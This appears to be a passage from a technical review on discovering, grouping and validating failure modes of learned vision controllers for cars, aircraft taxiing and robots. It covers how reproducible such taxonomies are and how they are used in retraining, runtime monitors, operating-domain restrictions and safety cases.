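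Comparing the failures with shuffled data helps to catch false groups. The tester shuffles each coordinate of the embedding separately among the failures, which breaks up combinations of features, and repeats the stability test. If the shuffled failures form equally stable groups, the stability of the real groups is not evidence of distinct failure modes. Even if the real groups are clearly more stable, they may not have different causes, so the tester still needs to check them with new latent codes and edited scenes.

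Two taxonomies can also group the same failures very differently and both be right. Suppose, to adapt an abstract example from Plumb and colleagues, that a controller fails whenever it is night or the road is wet. One run produces the groups "night" and "wet road by day", and another produces "wet road" and "dry road at night". Both pairs cover the same failures, but with 100 failures each from wet nights, dry nights and wet days, the adjusted Rand index between them is only 0.10. Recording night and wet road as separate labels, so that one failure can have both, removes the disagreement.

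### Tests with planted weaknesses

Speth and colleagues planted one fault in a traffic-sign classifier. Plumb and colleagues planted up to three in each of 100 classifiers that decided whether a simple drawing contained a square. The drawings varied in six to eight features, such as the colour of a circle or the texture of the background. To plant a fault, the researchers chose a combination of five to seven feature values and mislabelled every training image that had it. They then confirmed that each classifier failed on almost all of these images and on almost no others.

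Four discovery methods could each return ten groups. A group was matched to a weakness if at least 80% of the group's images came from that weakness. A weakness counted as found if its matched groups together covered at least 80% of the weakness's images. In a second experiment with photographs, both thresholds were 50%.

| Method | Weaknesses found in drawings | Weaknesses found in photographs |
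|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot, their own method | 88% | 48% |

Even the best method missed more than half of the weaknesses in photographs, despite the easier thresholds. All four methods found a smaller share when a classifier had more weaknesses. On the drawings, they often merged several weaknesses into one group. Plumb and colleagues examined ten cases where PlaneSpot had heavily merged weaknesses, and in eight of them the weaknesses were clearly separate on its two-dimensional map. The clustering step had therefore merged them, and a merged group of this kind could well recur in every run.

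Planted weaknesses may differ from natural ones. When Plumb and colleagues left the relevant images out of the training data instead of mislabelling them, none of 50 classifiers developed the intended weaknesses.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared a new method with three of these four on 886 public test cases from the creators of Domino. The new method did best, usually followed by Domino and then Spotlight. PlaneSpot, which had come first on the drawings, usually came last. Plumb and colleagues point out that these older test cases have only one planted weakness per classifier, so they cannot reveal merging.

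Konforti and colleagues match each known weakness to the group that fits it best and report the precision among that group's ten most typical members. They also report what share of the weakness's images the group contains, which exposes groups that are pure but tiny. Because only the best match is scored, returning more groups can never lower the precision score, even if most of them are meaningless. A tester who plants faults in a controller should therefore also count the groups that match no planted fault.

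### Whether people reach correct conclusions

A stable group can still mislead the person who reads it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students and a classifier that recognises objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images, from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of errors, and described where the classifier does badly. The researchers then looked for new photographs that fitted each description, and found enough for 136 of the 180. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average for the object.

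By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

How well a description fitted its group did not predict whether it was correct. Of the descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of these groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods pick out the errors within a larger, mostly unproblematic set. For example, if a classifier gets 90% of images of zebras with people right, a group made up of the other 10% would make it seem that the classifier always fails on such images.

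The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups. For 30%, all three descriptions differed from one another. Names can therefore vary widely even when the group's members are the same, so testing a taxonomy's names requires more than one person to name the groups.

### How reproducible model-written taxonomies are

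The recent studies of taxonomies written by language models cover text and software, not controllers. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) used a language model to build a taxonomy of the reasoning habits that distinguish two other models, and repeated the process with five random seeds. The runs produced 93 features, about 18 each. Most themes appeared in at least four of the five runs, while three themes appeared in three runs, two in two and one in a single run. In the first five rounds of updates, many features appeared in only one or two runs, so stopping early would have made the method look much less reproducible.

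*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on software problems for which researchers had published eight taxonomies. TnT-LLM calls a language model repeatedly to work through written summaries, while CLIMB clusters embeddings and then has a language model name the clusters. In five runs on the smallest task, CLIMB produced the same number of categories every time with four of five language models, while TnT-LLM's number varied with all five. But CLIMB's categories overlapped more. Across all the tasks, language models that independently applied the finished taxonomies also agreed less on CLIMB's than on TnT-LLM's. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.49 to 0.59 for CLIMB and 0.57 to 0.65 for TnT-LLM. People or models may therefore still apply a reproducible taxonomy inconsistently.

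The procedure for assigning failures to categories can distort their frequencies even if the list of categories never changes. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied 1,546 wrong answers by 12 language models to mathematics problems. About half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, but the program that assigned them kept only the first match. Changing the order in which it checked the categories moved one category's share from 26.4% to 76.4%. In that category, a model noticed an essential part of the problem and then dropped or misused it.

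The wording of the prompt mattered too. At first, the language model that inspected the answers hardly agreed with native-speaker reviewers about this category (κ = 0.147 against one set of reviewers), though two sets of reviewers agreed fairly well with each other (κ = 0.659). When Beesetty gave the model the reviewers' exact instructions, agreement rose to 0.636. Some of the original disagreement came from two translated problems that lacked a necessary clause. The model had counted these as reasoning failures. A road generator that draws the centreline in the wrong place could produce the same kind of false category.

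An overall agreement score can hide unreliable categories. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two language models gave matching labels to 71.3% of 600 outputs. They agreed on 90.3% of the outputs without a failure, but on none of those in which one early error spread unnoticed. Testers should therefore report agreement for each failure mode. Reconciling the groupings from several runs can reduce variation, and it raised the alignment score in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but testers should first measure how much the separate runs differ.

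### After the controller changes

When a team updates the controller, it should keep the old failure modes and the old generator, and rerun the stored scenes with the new controller from the same starting states, latent codes and random seeds. If it built a new taxonomy and compared it with the old one, the differences would mix the effect of the update with all the variation described so far. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which covers errors of language models, notes that a fixed taxonomy is often better for replicable comparisons.

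A test of a new controller should rerun the old one too. If some randomness remains and the old controller now fails on only 80% of its own stored failures, a new controller that fails on 78% has hardly improved. Stored failures also make any update look better than it is, since a small change in steering can turn a narrow failure into a success. Testing both controllers on the same fresh codes from each failure region gives a fairer comparison. Suppose the old controller fails on 72 of 100 and the new one on 40. This could mean that 38 scenes went from failure to success and 6 from success to failure. Those 6 scenes may show where failures have moved.

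A new search for failures of the updated controller completes the picture:

| Verdict | Stored failures | Fresh codes from the old region | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nearly all pass | Fail at about the base rate | Finds no failures that fit the name |
| Moved | Most pass | Fail much less often than before | Finds failures that fit the name elsewhere |
| Split | One describable part still fails | Fail in only part of the region | Finds mostly failures of that part |

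If a taxiing controller no longer follows the painted strip at 110 metres but follows a similar one further along, the failure mode has moved. If a car still fails in oncoming headlights on bends but no longer on straight roads, the mode has split and needs a narrower name. New failures that fit none of the old modes go into a separate set for clustering.

A failure mode's share of all failures is unsuitable for comparing versions of a controller. If three modes account for 40%, 30% and 30% of the failures and an update removes the largest, the other two rise to 50% each, even though the controller fails on them as often as before. Failure rates measured on the same scenes for each version do not have this problem.

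An update can also show that two entries belong together. Chen and colleagues, in their work on HiBug2, repaired a classifier's errors on one combination of tags and found that it also improved on combinations that shared some of those tags. They conclude that such combinations are not distinct bugs. If two of a controller's failure modes disappear after a change aimed at only one, the team should check whether they had the same cause and, if so, merge them.

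## Testing whether a failure taxonomy helps to fix or limit the controller

A taxonomy that stays the same across searches and VLMs may still not change how a team trains or operates its controller. To test whether the taxonomy is useful, the team has to act on it and compare the result with what the same effort would have achieved without it.

### When a failure mode is actionable

A failure mode is actionable if it meets four criteria. First, someone can check whether its condition holds, either in recorded data or while the vehicle is running. Second, the failure rate is clearly higher under that condition than elsewhere. Third, the failures also occur outside the generator, in a conventional simulator or on a real vehicle. Fourth, at least one decision depends on the mode, such as which data to collect or where not to drive.

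A mode described as "latent numbers 14 and 203 are both high" fails the first condition, because a car on the road has no latent code. Testers easily neglect the third condition. Slack and colleagues, in *Defuse*, and Chen and colleagues, in *Detect*, measured their repairs on images from the same generator that had supplied the new training images, so repairing a mode that existed only in the generator would have looked like a success.

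The fourth condition depends mostly on how specific the mode is. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, pairs each group of failures with a change to the training data. In one task, 299 of 300 attempts by one policy ended before the robot lifted a board. The proposed remedy is to collect demonstrations that start from the states where the attempts stop, instead of additional full demonstrations. A mode named "task not completed" would be too general to suggest this remedy.

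Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied such remedies in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*. Their robot succeeded in 80% of single manipulation tasks but in only 19 of 100 longer tasks that required it to move around a simulated kitchen. They attributed each of the 81 failures to the earliest error the robot did not recover from. Planning errors caused 17, a badly placed base 21, and imprecise handling of objects 43. They left the network that moves the robot unchanged and added separate aids, including demonstration videos for planning, a check of whether the arm can reach the object, and a small correction of the gripper's position. The success rate rose to 47%, and on a real robot it rose from 5 of 20 attempts to 13. Because these figures compare the improved robot only with the original, they show that the remedies worked but not that the team needed the diagnosis to choose them.

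### Collecting data for known modes

Gupta and colleagues compared targeted and uniform collection of additional training data for their indoor robot. They used the robot's failure modes to pick out risky parts of the building, such as places with featureless walls or thin objects, and collected 40,000 additional samples there. The failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when they collected the same number of samples uniformly.

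The comparison holds the amount of data constant, so the advantage comes from where the robot collected it, but this does not show that naming the failures mattered. The team would also have found the glass doors and blank walls from a map with a dot for every collision, without a VLM or a taxonomy. Training a third robot on 40,000 samples from around the recorded collisions would have shown whether naming the failures helped more than locating them.

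Names should have a clear advantage in a building where the robot has never driven. Nobody has a collision map of such a building, but a person can walk through it and find the glass doors. The fairest test of a taxonomy would therefore be to have two teams collect the new data in a second building, one using the names and the other using only example images of past failures.

Gupta and colleagues do not report how many test runs these rates are based on. With 100 runs per robot, the 95% interval for the difference of 16 percentage points would be about ±12 points. With 50 runs it would be about ±17 points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

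### Adding modes to a monitor

In their second experiment, they gave the taxonomy to a runtime monitor, a VLM that watches the recent camera images and warns of an approaching failure. They tested the prompt with and without a list of the known failure modes. The table shows F1 scores for the alarms. The last column is for a classifier trained on labelled failures.

| Test set | VLM without modes | VLM with modes | Trained classifier |
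|---|---|---|---|
| Dashcam videos, same dataset | 54.1 | 71.4 | 65.3 |
| Dashcam videos, another dataset | 69.6 | 77.9 | 25.2 |
| Indoor robot, same building | 67.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| Indoor robot, another building | 40.5 | 50.0 | 22.4 |

The modes helped in all four tests, including the two on unfamiliar data, where the trained classifiers did badly. The average warning also came earlier, 0.61 seconds before a crash instead of 0.47, and 1.21 seconds before an indoor collision instead of 0.76. A car at 50 km/h covers about 8 metres in 0.61 seconds, which is less than it needs to stop, so the dashcam monitor could make many crashes less severe but would prevent few of them.

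F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing the share of failures in the test set. If half of the videos showed a crash, a monitor that always raised the alarm would score 66.7, well above the 54.1 of the VLM without modes and not far below 71.4. The false-alarm rate would resolve this ambiguity, but Gupta and colleagues do not report it.

The experiment isolates the effect of adding the list to the prompt, but any sensible list might help as much, especially for dashcam videos, where the discovered modes resemble the standard categories of road accidents. A stricter control would give the VLM an equally long list from a road-safety handbook, or the failure modes of a different robot. If the score rose just as much, the improvement would not require the discovered taxonomy.

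Gupta and colleagues also connected the monitor to a second controller, a geometric planner. In the run they show, the robot's usual policy mistook a glass door for a free passage, the monitor recognised the situation, and the planner took over and avoided the collision.

### Turning a mode into a rule

A VLM can read a failure mode's name, but an engineer needs a more exact description to count how often the condition occurs in a million recorded scenes. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) introduced SEDE in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*. SEDE expresses a failure group as a rule over simulator settings. They tested it on three networks that monitor a car's driver, two that classify the direction of the head and one that locates points on the face.

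SEDE starts with real photographs on which the network failed, grouped by which parts of the network influenced the answer. For each group, an evolutionary search looks for simulator settings that produce similar but varied images. A second search turns these into images on which the network fails, and a third finds a close neighbour of each that the network gets right. A rule learner then looks for settings that separate the failures from their neighbours. A typical rule might be "head turned more than 50 degrees and tilted upward".

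Comparing the failures with close neighbours keeps the rule from listing everything the failures share, but it also removes any condition common to both groups, even one the failures depend on. SEDE therefore adds, for each missing setting, the range seen among the failures. These added ranges limit the rule to the area the search explored and are not evidence of causes.

To test the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images from each and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random simulator images. Accuracy on the rule-generated images was significantly lower in 25 of 26 cases. One head-direction network scored 87.0% on random images, but its accuracy within the rules ranged from 6.2%, a severe weakness, to 79.8%, which barely passed the significance test (p = 0.047). With 26 tests, that last result may be due to chance.

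The 26 rules cover all but five of the 31 groups. For those five, the simulator could not produce suitable images, in one case possibly because the drivers wore jewellery, which the simulator lacked. The failures in those groups were real, so a taxonomy has to keep them even though no rule describes them. The searches took about 80 hours per group with one simulator and 400 with a more detailed one.

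Failures found by a latent search have no simulator settings, so the tester must first measure readable properties of the scenes, such as brightness, the distance to the next vehicle, and whether the lane line is visible. The tester measures these in every failing scene and in passing scenes from the same starting states. The rule learner then works on these measurements, and its rule can use only quantities that the vehicle or its logs can supply later.

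### Diagnosing and retraining a taxiing controller

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), a study with Boeing, covers both finding a controller's failures and redesigning it. The study used the testing toolkit VerifAI on TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a wing camera. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds and stay there. In more than 4,000 simulated runs with random weather, time of day and position, it did so in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%.

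Fremont and colleagues had only six settings to examine, so they plotted the results instead of clustering them. The controller did badly in the early morning, at a point where another runway crosses, and on clear afternoons. The afternoon failures were surprising because the images were bright and sharp. They noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and was much fainter under cloud. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the irregular afternoon failures disappeared. Every failing run also succeeded when they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, so the steering rule was not at fault.

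They then trained a new network on the same number of images as before, but drawn from the whole range of conditions. This raised the success rate to 82% and removed the dependence on time and cloud, without anyone needing to know about the shadow. Spreading the samples more evenly gave 83%. The runway crossing remained a problem, and here the diagnosis was useful. When half of the training images came from the stretch around the crossing and about a third from the start of the runway, the success rate rose to 86%. The aircraft now rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still strayed several metres from the centreline there and did slightly worse elsewhere.

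In another experiment they trained the 82% network further with 20% more images. Adding images of all kinds raised the success rate to 85%, but adding only images of the crossing lowered it to 73%.

The table puts this result beside the other two retraining experiments, with all figures as failure or error rates.

| System | Before | After general data | After data aimed at known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
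| Indoor robot | 46% | 34% | 18% |
| Taxiing, further training | 18% | 15% | 27% |
| Points on the face | 19.9% | 22.6% | 13.9% |
| Head direction, simpler simulator | 48.4% | 55.7% | 43.9% |
| Head direction, detailed simulator | 49.0% | 44.4% | 30.3% |

Training data aimed at known failures worked better than general data in four of the five cases and much worse in the fifth. Fremont and colleagues do not explain the fifth result. The markings are obscured at the crossing, so training on those images may have done little to improve the network's position estimates while weakening what it had already learned. The other experiments covered several weaknesses at once. It seems safer to add data for all important failure modes together and to check the failure rate over the whole operating range, not only within the repaired modes.

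The last three rows are from Fahmy and colleagues, who retrained with 50 simulated images per rule and measured errors on real photographs. These rows are the best evidence here that a remedy found in a simulator carries over to real images. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. However, for every method they kept whichever of three retrained networks did best on the test photographs, so the absolute figures are too favourable. The photographs for head direction also showed only one person.

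### Predicting the mode before the failure

A monitor that predicts the kind of failure can do more than raise an alarm. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small network on the internal activity of two robot policies. At every step, the network outputs a failure score and a probability for each of ten failure modes, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it would learn the early signs of a failure rather than what one looks like after it has happened. The network takes under a millisecond per step.

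On unfamiliar tasks, it gave the best early warnings in four of six settings. Predicting the failure mode was harder. Podolinsky and colleagues report accuracy up to 79% higher than from always choosing the most common mode. But they count every mode equally, so always choosing the most common one scores only 10% if all ten modes occur, and a 79% improvement would then mean an accuracy of about 18%. The true mode was more often among the three most likely predictions, and they suggest preparing for the most dangerous of the three.

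They also paused the robot after an alarm and corrected it according to the predicted failure mode. In one simulated run, moving the gripper left put a bowl in the correct compartment of a rack, and in a run on a real robot, a correction let it pick up a mushroom it would have missed. They present these as demonstrations and did not measure how often such corrections succeed. The ten modes describe what the arm does wrong, not errors in interpreting the camera images, so they would mainly help to choose how to try again.

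Podolinsky and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that it limits false alarms and missed early warnings together. If no threshold can meet both limits, the method returns none, as it did in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limits. The two limits also determine what an alarm means:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α]

Here π is the share of runs that fail, β the smallest share of failures that the monitor detects in time, and α the largest share of successful runs with a false alarm. With β = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the bound is 75% if half of all runs fail, as in many test sets, but about 6% if only 2% fail. Most stops would then be unnecessary if a vehicle stopped at every alarm, so a monitor for a fairly reliable controller needs a far lower false-alarm rate than seems sufficient in laboratory tests.

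### Testing a repair against the same cause

After a repair, the controller may pass the stored failure scenes for trivial reasons, and random new scenes may not contain the old cause. The tester therefore needs new scenes that look different but cause failure for the same reason. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such scenes in a simulator for Autoware, an open-source driving system, starting from 30 failures. For each failure, a language model described the mechanism, for example that another road user blocks the car's route and the car fails to slow down. The model then proposed changes to the traffic, route or weather that should leave the mechanism intact, and fixed rules turned the proposals into runnable scenes. For comparison, the researchers gave language models only a summary of the scene and the type of violation.

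| Result, of 180 new scenes per method | With the mechanism | With the violation only |
|---|---|---|
| Some violation occurred | 94 | 87 |
| Same mechanism confirmed | 65 | 53 |
| Same mechanism confirmed or partly supported | 99 | 80 |

In one case, the simpler method started from a collision and produced a car running a red light. A test suite that only counted violations would have accepted that scene as a copy of the collision.

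The advantage in confirmed cases could be chance (p = 0.104), while the broader measure shows a clearer difference (p = 0.011). Both tests treat the 180 pairs of scenes as independent, but the pairs come from only 30 failures with six language models each, so the uncertainty is larger than these p-values suggest. With the mechanism written down, only 36% of the new scenes reproduced it, so a person has to check each scene before adding it to a regression suite. Nine of the 30 failures had no confirmed copy at first. Cao and colleagues found copies for three of these after up to four further rounds with feedback.

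The tester can generate new scenes by changing the latent code along directions that the attribute tests showed to be irrelevant, while keeping the suspected cause of failure in place. The old controller should fail on most of these scenes. If it does not, the suspected cause is incomplete, and the new controller's success on them would not be evidence that the repair worked.

### How often each mode would occur in operation

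A team with limited time should first repair the modes that will cause the most harm, and the number of failures found is a poor guide to that. Suppose a search found 100 failures, 60 in mode A and 40 in mode B. Let q(z) be the probability density with which the search produced scene z, and p(z) the density of that scene in operation. Each failure then gets the likelihood weight

w = p(z) / q(z)

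and a mode's share in operation is the sum of its weights divided by the sum of all weights. If the mean weight is 0.01 in mode A and 0.05 in mode B, the sums are 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 and 40 × 0.05 = 2.0. Mode A's share is 0.6 / 2.6, or about 23%, although it supplied 60% of the failures found.

Dividing instead by the number of runs gives a failure rate. If the search made 1,000 runs, mode A would cause a failure in about 0.06% of scenes in operation and mode B in 0.2%.

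A few large weights can decide the result. Suppose 39 of mode B's failures have a weight of 0.01 and one has a weight of 1.61. The mean is still 0.05, but without that single failure, mode A's share would be 61%. This problem shows up in the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is about 1.5 for mode B, so its 40 failures carry roughly as much information as one or two equally weighted ones. Long latent codes make this worse. If a search has shifted normally distributed codes by 3 units in total, a change of one standard deviation in the log weight changes the weight about twentyfold.

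The weights also require a known q, which random sampling provides but gradient search does not. After a gradient search, the tester can fit a Gaussian mixture to the failures, draw new codes from it along with some ordinary random codes, and calculate q from the combined distribution.

The density p is harder to obtain because the generator's distribution reflects its training data, not the vehicle's future routes. If 40% of generated scenes are at night but the fleet drives at night only 15% of the time, each night failure needs an extra weighting factor of 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38, and each day failure a factor of 0.85/0.60, or about 1.4. This corrects only for attributes someone has measured.

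Once a mode has a rule, a tester can avoid using the weights. The tester can use the rule to find how often the condition occurs in ordinary driving logs, which Fahmy and colleagues call the probability of exposure, and then measure the failure rate under that condition on fresh scenes. A condition present in one scene in 200 with a failure rate of 34% causes failures in 0.17% of all scenes. One present in one scene in ten with a failure rate of 3% causes failures in 0.3% of all scenes, so the condition with the lower failure rate causes more failures overall.

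### Restricting the operating conditions

If a team cannot repair a failure mode, it can keep the controller out of the conditions where the failure occurs. This narrows the controller's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which an automated system is supposed to work, such as places, weather and times of day. For the taxiing aircraft, excluding the runway crossing would be simple because the aircraft knows its position. Excluding the aircraft's own shadow would be harder, because banning clear afternoons would also rule out many safe runs, and banning visible shadows would require a reliable shadow detector.

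Learned vision systems often have this difficulty. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore derive the domain from recorded conditions. Each recorded point xᵢ has a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined value is

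α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x))

and a condition x belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. For known bad conditions, α has to stay below a lower limit. If it does not, the method repeatedly narrows the function that contributes most until it does.

A failure taxonomy could supply the conditions in which the controller fails. The method would then exclude regions around the failures found, defined by whatever variables the team has recorded. If those variables don't include the visibility of the lane line, the method will exclude the wrong regions, and safe and unsafe scenes will have the same recorded values.

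The benefit of excluding the conditions a rule describes depends on how much higher the failure rate is inside the rule than outside it. For the weakest rule in SEDE, the rates were 20% inside and 13% outside. If such a rule covered 5% of operation, excluding that 5% would lower the overall failure rate only from about 13.4% to 13.0%. If the failure rate inside the rule were 94%, the same loss of use would lower the overall rate from about 17% to 13%.

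### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Finding the conditions that trigger hazards is already part of the automotive specification ISO/PAS 21448, as Fahmy and colleagues note, so a failure taxonomy fits naturally into the argument. For each failure mode, the team can state the condition, its estimated exposure, the failure rates on fresh scenes before and after the remedy, and the evidence from outside the generator. If the remedy is to exclude the condition from the permitted use, the case also needs the detection rate of the mechanism that keeps the vehicle out of that condition.

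A taxonomy can help limit the rate of failures it doesn't cover, but it can't show that the team has found every failure mode. To set the limit, the team draws new scenes from the permitted operating conditions, runs the controller, and counts failures that fit no known mode. If there are none in N independent scenes, the true rate of such failures is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, or 0.1% for 3,000 scenes. This holds only for the distribution that supplied the scenes, so scenes from a generator limit the failure rate on the road only as far as the generator reproduces road conditions. Even with a limit of 0.1%, a fleet that meets a million such scenes a day could still have up to 1,000 unexplained failures daily.
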